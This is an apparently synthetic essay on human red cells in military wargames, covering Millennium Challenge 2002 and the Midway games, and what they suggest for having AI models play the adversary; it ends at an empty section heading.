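# Lessons from human red cells for using AI to play adversaries in wargames

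## What is a red cell, and what is it for?

A wargame is a made-up conflict in which people make decisions and deal with the results. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, find holes in plans and try out ways of fighting not yet used in war. The modern form comes from Prussia, where an officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules in the 1820s for manoeuvring troops on a map. The chief of the general staff saw their *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame") in 1824 and recommended it to the whole army. By the middle of the twentieth century, most armed forces accepted the method, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

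*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of the two sides to the same Prussian game, which had blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its enemy. Blue still represents the sponsor's own forces, and the people who play the enemy are called the red cell. William McCarty Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, thought the value of a game lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room" waiting for the other side to make a mistake.

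### One turn of a game

In an invented example, a navy's head of plans wants to know whether the navy could land a brigade on an allied island within ten days. Six officers play Blue and send the brigade in two convoys, by night, towards the island's only large port. In another room, four people play the hostile neighbour. They know only what the neighbour's radar and patrol aircraft would have detected, which is one of the two convoys. They could attack it, but they decide to mine the approach to the port instead.

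The staff who run the game collect both sets of orders. They work out how many mines the neighbour's ships could lay in a night, roll a die against a table of likely losses, and announce that one transport has sunk and the port will stay shut for five days. Blue now has most of a brigade at sea with nowhere to unload it, and the next turn begins. A month later the head of plans reads a report with the unwelcome finding that the plan works only if the port stays open.

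The head of plans is the sponsor, the person or organisation that pays for the game and uses its results. The staff in the middle are control, or the white cell. They enforce the rules, keep the story coherent and settle disputes. Control also adjudicates, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. In free adjudication, an experienced umpire judges the outcome. In rigid adjudication, tables and rules determine it. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the tables but lets the umpire overrule them. In some games, the players and umpires agree on what would probably have happened.

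The red cell could lay mines because this was free play, in which each side may choose any move its forces could really make and nobody fixes the outcome beforehand. Free play depends heavily on control's restraint, since an umpire who could close the port could as easily have ruled that the mines missed. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wants adjudicators to use a light touch, and warns that they can become a "dominant player". It is also uneasy about moderation, the practice of nudging extreme results back towards the average, because an extreme result may expose how badly a plan copes with bad luck.

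### How much freedom the enemy needs

Not every game calls for free play. Francis McHugh, whose 1966 textbook for the Naval War College is still quoted in the British handbook, advised designers to choose one main purpose, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for making decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* makes the same division between what it calls learning games and analytic games. It describes the enemy side as an active adversary, "possibly constrained based on the requirements of each wargame".

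Those constraints can be appropriate in training. A crew practising submarine hunting at sea learns little if the enemy sinks its ship on the first morning. Dale Rielage's *War Gaming Must Get Red Right* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017) described the enemy in much American fleet training as "largely a scripted affair", which organisers shape so that crews complete particular tasks. But crews then face a predictable enemy. Rielage wanted more free play at sea as well, and thought the navy would find it uncomfortable.

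When a wargame is meant to explore, the people playing the enemy need more freedom. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used wargames to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. Its staff came to suspect, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the screen of escorts. They could not have found this if the players had been confined to the accepted view of how submarines attacked.

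There are two ways to play such an enemy, and Rielage saw a use for both. Skilled officers who ignore the adversary's doctrine and use its weapons as well as they can will show the worst those weapons could do. Specialists who try to reproduce the adversary's habits and beliefs will show what Blue is more likely to face. The specialists must pass up clever moves that the real enemy would not think of, but those limits come from evidence about the enemy. Most of the trouble with red cells starts with limits that come from the sponsor's timetable or hopes.

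Free play matters most when the game is a test of a concept, a proposed new way of fighting. John Sandoz led the red side in an American joint experiment of 1999 and 2000 on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers, set around 2015. Sandoz (2001) argued in *Red Teaming* that a red player in such a test is "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary", whose job is to push the concept until it fails. Intelligence reports alone are not enough to play that adversary, because they describe what an enemy already has, not how it would respond to the concept. Sandoz's example was Kosovo, where Serb forces put out decoys and switched on their air defences only occasionally, and NATO aircraft had to stay at heights from which they bombed less accurately.

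Sandoz's director, Ted Gold, raised a fair objection in the paper's foreword: facing the most formidable opponent possible too early can kill a good idea that only needed more work. He recommended choosing the moment carefully rather than doing without the opponent. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), from a study Gold co-chaired for the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set this standard for a test: "Concepts can fail; experiments fail only if nothing is learned." By that standard the board faulted Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American game billed as an experiment, because its organisers had orchestrated events in a way that ruled out free play.

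### Other things people call red teams

Terminology varies. The board used "red team" for at least three jobs: playing an adversary, acting as devil's advocate against a plan, and giving senior people independent advice. Many American officers also call the enemy's players the Red Team. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a red cell, which plays the opposing force inside a game, from a red team, which challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions whether or not there is a game. Opposing force, or OPFOR, is the usual name for the enemy side in a military exercise with real troops.

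Red teamers can argue against a plan without playing a role. A committee under Donald Rumsfeld did this kind of red teaming in 1998, when it reviewed the ballistic missile threat to the United States using the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about what hostile states might do. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) argues that the US Army should put people trained in this kind of red teaming in every headquarters down to the battalion, to work as planners, and criticizes the army for mostly limiting them to briefly playing the enemy.

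The other common meaning comes from computer security. Since the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using such teams to probe classified systems, a red team has also been a group that attacks a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find the weak points. AI companies have borrowed the term. Majumdar and colleagues define AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. So "AI red team" can mean people attacking an AI or an AI playing an enemy. The two have almost nothing in common beyond the name, and only the AI that plays an enemy is a red cell. (The CIA does not help. After the attacks of September 2001 it set up a unit called Red Cell, whose business is intelligence and not wargames.)

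### Constrained, sanitized, ignored

A red cell can fail its sponsor by being lazy or ignorant, but the failures that other people cause are more interesting. The island game can illustrate them.

A red cell is constrained when someone keeps it from making moves that the real enemy could make. For example, the control team might tell the red cell's four players that they can't use mines this week, because the brigade has to get ashore for the later turns to happen.

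A red cell is sanitized when it is allowed to act but portrays an enemy milder or more like ourselves than the real one. For example, the players' briefing might describe a neighbour that will ask for talks as soon as it loses a ship, though nothing in the neighbour's history suggests it would.

A red cell is ignored when it plays well but the sponsor sets the result aside. For example, the sentence about the port goes into an annex, and the navy adopts the plan unchanged.

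These failures can overlap. A controller who refloats the sunken transport constrains the enemy's move and discards its finding in one ruling. As the training case showed, not every limit is a failure. That depends on whether the limit defeats the purpose of the game and whether the sponsor knows about it. Members of the Defense Science Board had seen similar problems in red teams. Some lacked the resources to challenge Blue, some had been "captured" by the bureaucracy, and some were too far from the decision to affect it. The board noted that a team can cause its own capture by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants to hear.

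Sanitizing also happens by accident, through mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an enemy thinks and acts like one's own side. In the island game, a red player who has spent a career on large warships keeps the neighbour's missile boats in harbour, because that is how the player's own navy protects valuable ships. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, treats mirror-imaging as a constant danger in their work. Its chapter on *Improving Intelligence Analysis* advises them not to fill gaps in their knowledge of another country by assuming that it will do what the US government would do.

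Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that the US Naval War College had gamed the Pacific campaign so often that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Rielage, in the U.S. Naval Institute article, thinks this is true of the broad course of the campaign but not of the fighting. American officers playing Japan had assumed that navies in similar circumstances make similar choices, so they used the Japanese fleet as they would have used their own. The real Japanese navy had prepared for gun and torpedo battles at night, and both this preference and the power of its torpedoes surprised the Americans. A smaller, modern example of navies choosing differently is that Russia and China shelter submarines in tunnels, while the US Navy has never built such tunnels because it believes submarines are safest at sea.

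Mirror-imaging can affect even the decision to fight. An essay on wargaming strategy published by CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, reports that strategic-level players have been reluctant to start hostilities on their own when American personnel play Red. A red cell's restraint is therefore poor evidence that a real adversary would be cautious, and the essay acknowledges that even the adversary may not know in advance what it would do.

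### Why anyone would give the job to a machine

Good red players are scarce. Ian Sullivan, a senior US Army intelligence official, commanded the red side in nine of the twelve wargames he played over five years. His *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) explains that a red commander has to turn knowledge of an enemy's ships and missiles into a campaign, fight it, and then explain it to Blue players who may protest that Red "cheated". Few people get enough practice at this. The Naval War College has had a naval intelligence detachment since 1976, created to supply a dedicated opponent for its games, but as the number of possible enemies grew, the detachment turned to finding outside specialists for each event. Rielage calls the result "essentially a pickup team" of people who know their subjects but have seldom worked together.

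Figures on how many people could play an enemy well are harder to find. Oren found 235 posts for certified red-team members in the whole US Army, including reserves, in September 2024, and reports that the army stopped funding the school that trained them in October 2021, freeing $2.5 million for other uses. Those posts are mainly for people who critique plans, so the count is only an indirect sign of how many could play an enemy. But the two jobs share some training, and the school taught officers and civilians to see a problem from the other side.

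*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) argues that human red-teaming takes a lot of resources, is hard to scale up, and depends on which analysts are available and what biases they bring. This is the usual argument for using language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text. In November 2025, Wolfe's institute, the National Security Institute at George Mason University, had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. *From Strategy to Code* (2025) records the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment that same month. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University planned to open a laboratory for such work, called GenWar, in 2026, and Army Times reported that its AI agents would play staff advisers "or even enemy leaders".

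AI could also make games easier to repeat. Human players choose differently each time, so it is easy to draw a false lesson from a single game. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends running several games, with different players or starting conditions, before drawing firm conclusions, but few sponsors can afford to. A model could play the mining of the port fifty times in an afternoon, each time against a different version of the Blue plan.

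AI most clearly addresses two of the three complaints about human players, their cost and availability. It less clearly addresses the third, bias, because a model's habits come from its training text and from whoever writes its instructions. Fifty runs of one model may repeat the same bias, whereas four human players might disagree with one another.

Some wargamers would also say that the result is no longer a wargame. In its handbook, NATO Allied Command Transformation requires human players to make the decisions, and classes anything an automated system decides as computer-assisted analysis. Taken strictly, this rule excludes games in which AI plays every side. It less clearly excludes games in which a human Blue faces an AI enemy, because the handbook treats the opposing force as one of several sources of friction, alongside scripted events and playing cards, and none of these has to be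 a person.

A language model in a red cell could be meant to imitate either the adversary or the people who play the adversary. Mather, one of the Johns Hopkins staff working on the problem, told SIGNAL Media that it is hard to tell how well a model can imitate human players imitating an adversary, and "much harder" to tell how well it can imitate the adversary itself. A model that successfully imitated the human players would play the enemy as an American red cell does, including its mirror-imaging.

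## What was done to the red force in Millennium Challenge 2002?

Millennium Challenge 2002, the Defense Science Board's example of a test with no free play, is also the best-documented case of a sponsor overruling its own red cell. The red commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August, three days before the game ended, lists the limits placed on the red force, usually with the date, the reason the game's controllers gave and an estimate of the harm to the test. Joint Forces Command, the American headquarters that sponsored the game, later produced its own 752-page report. Both reports took years to become public. According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon released it eleven years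 later, after reviews by five agencies, with parts blacked out.

### What the command was testing

Joint Forces Command had to work out how the American services should fight together in future, and Congress had ordered it to hold a large experiment. Its main idea was "rapid decisive operations", which meant defeating a regional power in weeks instead of months by hitting carefully chosen points while also applying diplomatic and economic pressure. This depended on two other ideas. Effects-based operations meant choosing each action for what it would make the enemy do, whether or not it destroyed much. Operational net assessment pooled analysis from several intelligence agencies to describe the enemy as a set of connected parts, so that a staff could work out the effects of striking any one of them.

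*Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an official account by an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that, with a better headquarters and these two tools, the American force of 2007 could carry out rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy". Because the hypothesis specified a determined enemy, a Blue win would prove very little if control held the enemy back. *Military Transformation* (2002), a report by the GAO, which audits for Congress, describes the intended enemy as a regional power with ways of keeping American forces out, which could include anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles, mines, and chemical and biological weapons.

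Myers put the cost at $250 million and the size at 13,500 personnel in 25 places, with 42 linked simulation programs. Some troops actually parachuted and landed from the sea, and computers simulated the rest of the war. GAO found that the command planned to spend about half of a $103 million budget on the event, while the services paid to run their own forces.

The game ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The scenario was set in 2007 in a Middle Eastern country where a powerful general in the south had stopped obeying a weak government. Officials never named the country. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) took it to be Iran, with a regime that apparently behaved more like Iraq's. Van Riper played the rogue general and led a red force of 90 people. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue force of 350.

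According to Van Riper's report, the command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, but not rejection. This suggests that the command expected to keep the concept in some form.

### Twenty-one missiles that Blue never found

Van Riper already had a grievance from Unified Vision 2001, a smaller game for the same command in May 2001, in which he had played a landlocked regional power. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, control told him at a crucial point in the fighting that Blue had just destroyed all 21 of Red's deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but control assumed that American sensors would be good enough to find them by the date of the scenario.

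A game can reasonably assume better sensors if it is testing something else, such as how quickly a headquarters passes on orders. But effects-based operations depend on knowing the enemy well, so by assuming better sensors, control had assumed an answer to one of the hardest questions about the concept. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. Van Riper complained and was promised that the next year's game would be honest and have free play. General William "Buck" Kernan, who headed the command, repeated the promise in public on the eve of Millennium Challenge, saying, "The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

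### The strike on the fleet

Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands that would expire on 27 July. By Van Riper's account, the rogue general had twice tried to open talks and failed. Large American forces were already in the Gulf, and the United States had recently announced a policy of attacking threats before they fully developed. The general concluded that Blue would attack no matter what Red did, so he chose to strike first.

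Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft at about the same time, while speedboats packed with explosives ran at the fleet. Together they overwhelmed its missile defences. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes", and Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Zenko puts the number of ships lost at nineteen, while a Guardian report quoted by a reader of Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) puts it at sixteen. Both counts include the aircraft carrier.

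Because Blue could listen to its radios and telephones, Red had prepared the attack using couriers for the most sensitive messages and flashing lights from airfield towers to send aircraft off. Blue still had warning of the attack. According to an American intelligence summary of 15 July, quoted by Van Riper and part of the operational net assessment, Red aircraft seemed to be practising to hit an important American ship with several kinds of missile at once. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue did not react.

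The command did not really dispute this part. At a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, reporters asked about the strike (Kernan and Cash, 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, recalled that control had known the attack was coming and had watched Blue's staff miss it, although Bell seemed to sense it. The net assessment was supposed to let Blue see everything, and Cash told the reporters, "Well, obviously, it failed." So within a few days, while the red force was still mostly free to act, the game had produced a clear result on one of the main concepts.

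Kernan disputed the size of the disaster. The real ships had to stay in fixed training lanes close to the American coast, and the simulation moved the imaginary fleet to match, which put it within sight of the enemy's shore. The navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The software that ran the ships' defences had also started firing at commercial traffic, so control had switched part of it off. These are good reasons not to rely on the number of ships sunk.

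Another flaw, discovered later, was that some of Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles fired from aircraft because of how the simulations were linked. A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface ships, who had judged the damage originally, reassessed it, leaving out every hit by an air-launched missile. Only the cruiser *Antietam* came off the list of losses. The reassessment does not address Kernan's point about the fleet's position, but that point does not explain why Blue's staff had no idea that an attack was coming.

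Some critics have gone further and accused Van Riper of inventing forces. A reader commenting on the website Fabius Maximus alleged that he put missiles on fishing boats too small to carry them and moved units around the map at will. The site's author asked for documents, but none appeared. Van Riper wrote in his report that Red had to justify each of its weapons in detail while the command was designing the game, which is evidence against the accusation.

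### What Red could not do before the strike

The red force that sank the fleet was already working under several limits. Seventeen days of scenario time passed between the last preparatory session and the start of the game. Red had planned to spend those days laying mines and firing on American ships from unmarked merchant vessels, as a weaker navy would to keep a stronger one out. Control allowed neither, because Blue's staff could not revise their orders during the gap. Blue therefore started the game with a carrier group, an amphibious group and minesweeping forces already in the Gulf. Van Riper rated the harm to the test as moderate. That seems fair, although control could have avoided most of it by starting Blue's ships outside the strait.

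During the first two days, control also stopped Red from hiding whether the rogue general was secretly working with the country's Supreme Leader, because the officials who would have handled that question for Blue were too busy with their real jobs. Van Riper considered this restriction significant, since the concepts being tested were supposed to combine diplomacy with force and this was a diplomatic problem.

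From nine in the evening until nine in the morning, Red could not start any significant attack, because Blue had too few people to run its side of the simulation around the clock (a shortage that AI players might ease). Zenko describes this as a rule for both sides, but the messages in Van Riper's report show that it became one-sided. Control rewrote the rule on 28 July and again on 29 July. In the last version for land forces, Red was not to start combat "but Blue may". A quiet period that applies equally to both sides makes a game somewhat less realistic. Once only one side could attack, nobody should have used the night's results to judge the concepts, as Van Riper warned.

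Some limits on Red were technical. Part of the simulation was tied to real-world military systems, so Red had to announce its ballistic missile launches in advance and keep them to set hours. Red also asked for terrorists to shoot down an airliner in Blue's service. Control refused because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop and change the run. These limits need not have been meant to hinder Red. But announcing launches in advance left Red little chance of surprising Blue with them, and the command was trying to find out how Blue would cope with surprise.

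### Refloating the ships

After the strike, thousands of real troops were still waiting in North Carolina and California to carry out an invasion. Kernan directed the exercise's control team to restore the sunken fleet, and later told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice".

Restoring lost units is the most famous intervention, and probably the easiest to defend. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that someone killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next thirteen days or be brought back for thirteen more days of experiment. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog essay, accepts this argument, though it finds much of the command's defence unconvincing. Wargames often restore lost units for the same reason.

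Restarting with another fleet does no harm if the record still shows that the first was lost. But control also issued a new damage assessment. According to Van Riper's report, control's version listed far fewer ships destroyed than the naval officer's, and none of them was a major warship or an amphibious ship. Control had asked how many ships Blue would need to carry on, and ruled on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF stands for joint task force, the Blue command.) Control's rulings continued to differ from the simulation's results in the same way until the end, including for air and land forces.

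*Six Rules for Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015) is by Gary Anderson, a retired Marine colonel who was on the red team, and Dave Dilegge, who supported the game for the Defense Department. They recall that control restored Blue's fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. Control promised that the analysis would note the earlier runs, but they write that it did not.

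When a reporter remarked that the Blue fleet had been sunk, Kernan replied, "True, it was." Someone who read only control's ruling would not have known about the sinking.

### The red commander loses his command

The live invasion had to take place during the 36 hours when the command had the C-17 transport aircraft, but Blue had not yet cleared a way through Red's air defences. On 29 July the exercise director, Air Force Brigadier General Jim Smith, began sending orders about Red's forces straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, George Utter, a retired colonel who worked full-time for the command. According to the Army Times story reprinted by Fabius Maximus, Smith was Utter's boss outside the exercise. Van Riper found out about the orders that morning, when Utter was giving the staff instructions that differed from Van Riper's.

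According to e-mails in Van Riper's report, control gave instructions that afternoon for each type of Red anti-aircraft battery. Those still working were to turn on their radars, revealing their positions to Blue, and absorb Blue's attacks for thirteen hours. If that did not clear the way, control would turn off the rest during the next two hours. A second message that evening referred to "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the balance of forces at the landing sites. Zenko reports that control also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in the troops.

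Real soldiers did need to land on time, but control could meet that need without stopping Red from firing, because Red's missiles existed only in the simulation. Control could have let Red fire, recorded how many aircraft Blue would have lost, and then allowed the landing to go ahead, as it had done with the fleet. Instead, it kept Red from firing, so the exercise produced no estimate of those losses.

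Van Riper told his staff to follow the chief of staff's orders, and stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. In a news story copied in Life During Wartime's *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002), the command's spokesman, Navy Captain John Carman, said there was no record that Van Riper had quit. From then on, Smith and the senior adviser to the Blue side set the main conditions of the battle, so one of the people deciding what the enemy did was there to help Blue. Van Riper rated this as "very significant", his most serious grade, which he gave to very few things. He called several other defects in the game minor. If an AI played the red commander, there might be no one to resign, and the same takeover would need only a change to the AI's instructions.

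### Chemical weapons and the enemy's character

On the same day, Van Riper announced that Red would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland the next day. Smith refused permission. The stated reason was that a chemical attack did not fit the "persona" that the exercise's designers had created for the rogue general.

Van Riper replied that he was using the persona prepared for the game, and that this persona was clearly ready to use chemical weapons if Blue attacked the mainland. The two sides disagreed about what the same fictional character would do. At the September briefing, Cash supported the refusal, recalled how much work had gone into creating the character, and said of Van Riper, "He didn't have that same persona."

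Control kept changing its reason, which makes the dispute easier to judge from outside than if character had been the only one. When Red asked again on 1 August, control answered that a proper Blue response would involve information too highly classified for the game. Two days later, Blue's senior adviser took control of where Red's chemical weapons were. At the briefing, Kernan gave the aircraft as a third reason. A lasting chemical on the landing sites would have forced Blue to wait until it cleared, and the command could not extend the 36 hours. "So we basically said he can't do it right now," he told reporters.

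Kernan's is the convincing reason, and it is practical. The trouble is that Van Riper first heard a different one. If control says "we can't fit this in", everyone knows that the game left out an important threat, and can say so in the results. If control says "he wouldn't do that", the limit turns into a claim about the enemy, and a reader might conclude that such an enemy would hold back. An order that constrained Red had become a sanitized portrait of it. (An AI that refused to plan a chemical attack because of its developer's safety rules could leave the same false impression.)

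The weapons stayed in the game for Blue to find and destroy, and Red used them as bait to draw Blue into unfavourable fights. On 5 August, Blue bombed the last storage site. Van Riper records that the controllers ruled the attack completely effective, with no casualties. Cash, describing what appears to be the same attack, told reporters that the bombing would have spread the chemical and that "we should've never allowed the strike". Kernan spoke of "horrific effects" on civilians.

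### A surrender and a death

By the first week of August, control was writing much of the story in advance. In the plot, Blue had to take four disputed islands. On 5 August, Blue's planners calculated that they could not gather enough strength against the defenders. Control ordered Red to script a surrender on two of the islands, leaving Blue only two to attack.

Van Riper suggested three explanations. The designers might have made Red too strong, the net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate, or the simulation might have left Red with more troops than it should have had. Any of these would have been worth knowing, but the scripted surrender made it impossible to tell which was right.

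Blue was also hunting the rogue general. Red put his position into the simulation from 1 August, but Blue's surveillance could not find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day, until a raid killed him on 9 August, the date already planned for his death. As in Unified Vision, the concepts depended on Blue finding something it could not find, so control supplied the information.

Control's help with another raid was later used as evidence for one of the concepts under test. Early in the game, Blue planned a special forces operation against a terrorist group. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited the operation as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper's report says that the information had come from control's own special forces staff, not from the assessment. Staff later "reverse-engineered" the operation to connect it to the assessment's database. Of all the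 interventions, this is the hardest to excuse on grounds of time or money, because the invasion did not depend on it. It also credited operational net assessment with a success it had not produced.

### Counting the interceptors

Blue could also use weapons that did not yet exist. Red could use only what its country might reasonably own in 2007, but Zenko reports that Blue had equipment the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including a laser carried on an aircraft.

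Van Riper's figures for missile defence make it possible to check one case. American ships would need a new interceptor, the SM-3 Block 1B, to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the first 50 were due in 2008, a year after the story took place. During the game Blue fired 68 interceptors of one kind and 49 of another:

68 + 49 = 117 fired

117 − 50 = 67 more than would have existed

Even that version assumes that all 50 had arrived a year early. Otherwise, Blue would have had none. Van Riper concluded that nobody should draw any lesson from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence. For most of Blue's future equipment, however, he thought the simulation was too crude to show whether the advantage had affected the test.

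Giving Blue a future weapon is normal in a game about the future, but letting it fire more than twice as many as the programme would supply is different, because running out is one of the main problems a defender faces when an enemy fires many missiles at once.

### The command's defence

At the September briefing, Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. In an exercise, the two sides practise what they already know how to do, whereas the sponsor of an experiment needs certain events to happen so that it can collect data on them. The aircraft, ships and soldiers were available only for short periods, partly because of the war in Afghanistan, and the whole event had to fit into about seventeen days. Van Riper had chosen to see only the red side, so he did not know about all of these constraints. Kernan agreed that much of his criticism was valid from the red side's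 perspective. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, told Army Times that in anything so large "certain things are scripted".

The schedule was real and explains why control interfered, but it does not make the results better evidence. The distinction between an experiment and an exercise also seems to weaken Kernan's case, because experiments are where Sandoz most wanted an enemy free to push the concept until it failed. Cash similarly said at the briefing that, as an experimenter, "I want the concept to fail." But he thought trying to make it fail was the job of a red team criticizing a concept on paper, and that Van Riper had confused this with leading an opposing force. If Cash was right, the command had spent $250 million on an experiment in which the opposing force was not supposed to test the concept.

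Kernan told reporters that he had used the words "free play" and wished he hadn't. He still denied that the command had decided anything in advance, and Mayer denied that anyone had falsified the results.

The command's own final report does not support those denials. Zenko quotes its conclusion that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". The command also accepted that the early changes to the rules of engagement had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage. Van Riper had said that the outcome was settled by 31 July, just over a week into the three-week game.

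Anderson and Dilegge blame the way the command organized the game more than any one order. The staff who had developed the concepts also oversaw control, Red and Blue, without any separation between them, so they could overrule a result that embarrassed their work. Zenko is more forgiving of the people involved. He thinks Congress made trouble inevitable by asking for live troops and simulations at once, and he points out that Van Riper arrived as a firm sceptic who wanted to show that the concepts were flawed. Van Riper's scepticism is a good reason to be cautious about his ratings, but it matters less for his account of the orders, because he copied many of them from control's e-mails and the command's conclusion agrees with his.

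### What the results were still good for

The scripting did not invalidate every result. The command tested a system that let Bell plan and give orders from a transport aircraft in flight, in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. Kernan reported that Bell lost contact for only about fifteen minutes. Nothing Red did or was stopped from doing affects that result. The same is mostly true of the trial of the standing headquarters, a team of 55 specialists that helped an army corps take over the Blue side at less than two weeks' notice.

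The exercise is weaker evidence for anything that depended on the enemy's reactions, including the claim that American forces could beat a determined enemy quickly. Van Riper pointed out that Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting stopped, despite all the help the controllers had given Blue.

*Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006) records that Carman, a spokesman for the command, announced that the game had validated all the major concepts. But by 17 September, Kernan was sending only two of the four main concepts forward for approval. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, saying they needed more work.

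## How else has the enemy side been softened, overruled or exaggerated?

Wargamers had a favourite story about refloated ships long before Millennium Challenge. In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. In the usual telling, an admiral brought back two aircraft carriers that enemy bombers had sunk in the game. A month later, American aircraft sank those two carriers and two others in the real battle. The U.S. Naval Institute column that took the enemy in Millennium Challenge to be Iran retold the story as a warning about rigged games, without giving a source. The evidence for it is weaker than you would expect for such a famous story, and the admiral may well have been right to bring the carriers back.

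### The dice before Midway

Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, hosted the games on the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran them and was the senior umpire. The officer playing the Americans found the Japanese carriers and sent land-based bombers from Midway against them. An umpire threw dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in the next game, which covered later attacks on New Caledonia and Fiji.

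Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum, examined the sources for this story in *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). No records of the games survive, and the story comes entirely from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, who led *Akagi*'s air group, and Masatake Okumiya. Doane treats it as one eyewitness's account. But *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, quotes the passage at length, and the passage names Okumiya as the umpire who threw the dice. That makes two witnesses, though they told the story together, nine years later, in a book about why Japan lost.

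Fuchida is also an unreliable witness. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. Dienesch (2013), in *Midway to Understanding*, calls Fuchida's book strikingly biased and reports the view of two other historians, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, that Fuchida meant to shift the blame onto Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers. The blogger suspects that the passage about the games similarly protected Yamamoto's reputation at Ugaki's expense. This is a guess, though Ugaki died before he could answer. The story is plausible, but its details are too doubtful to rely on heavily.

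If Ugaki did cut the hits, he had a good reason. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the carriers much as they had in the game, and missed with every bomb. Bombers flying level at high altitude could not hit a ship that was turning at speed. The blog quotes Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College and thought the Japanese umpires "perfectly justified". Rubel had seen the problem in the college's own classes. In a student game, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two with a ten-sided die, then rolled five hits in a row and crippled a larger Blue fleet. The chance of that is

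0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about three in ten thousand. A sponsor who redesigned the fleet because of those five rolls would have learned about dice, not about the enemy.

Rubel was more critical of how the Japanese planners handled a question raised during their games. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed Nagumo's while he was attacking Midway, which is what the Americans later did. The planners seem to have let the question drop. Their plan relied on surprise, and playing out an ambush would have meant admitting that the Americans might know they were coming. They also did not order wider searches of that part of the ocean.

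The US Navy's official history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, gives a stronger version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the real American commander later did and an umpire ruled it "impossible". Parshall and Tully tell a similar story. The blogger traced their footnote to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who had heard the story second-hand and did not name his source. Fuchida and Okumiya leave the story out, although it would have helped their case a great deal.

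The blogger also describes a less famous set of games on 25 May, the day before the carriers sailed. This time the American carriers came out. Both were sunk, but so was one Japanese carrier, and two more were damaged. Nobody seems to have overruled that result, though such losses would have wrecked the timetable for the rest of 1942. The blogger says the games also led to an order that Nagumo keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, Nagumo had the reserve aircraft rearmed to bomb the island instead. Less than fifteen minutes later, a scout reported the American fleet.

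So the Midway games are weak evidence that umpires cheated, but they share one feature with Millennium Challenge: the man with the final say on every ruling was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan was being tested.

### Before and after the famous cases

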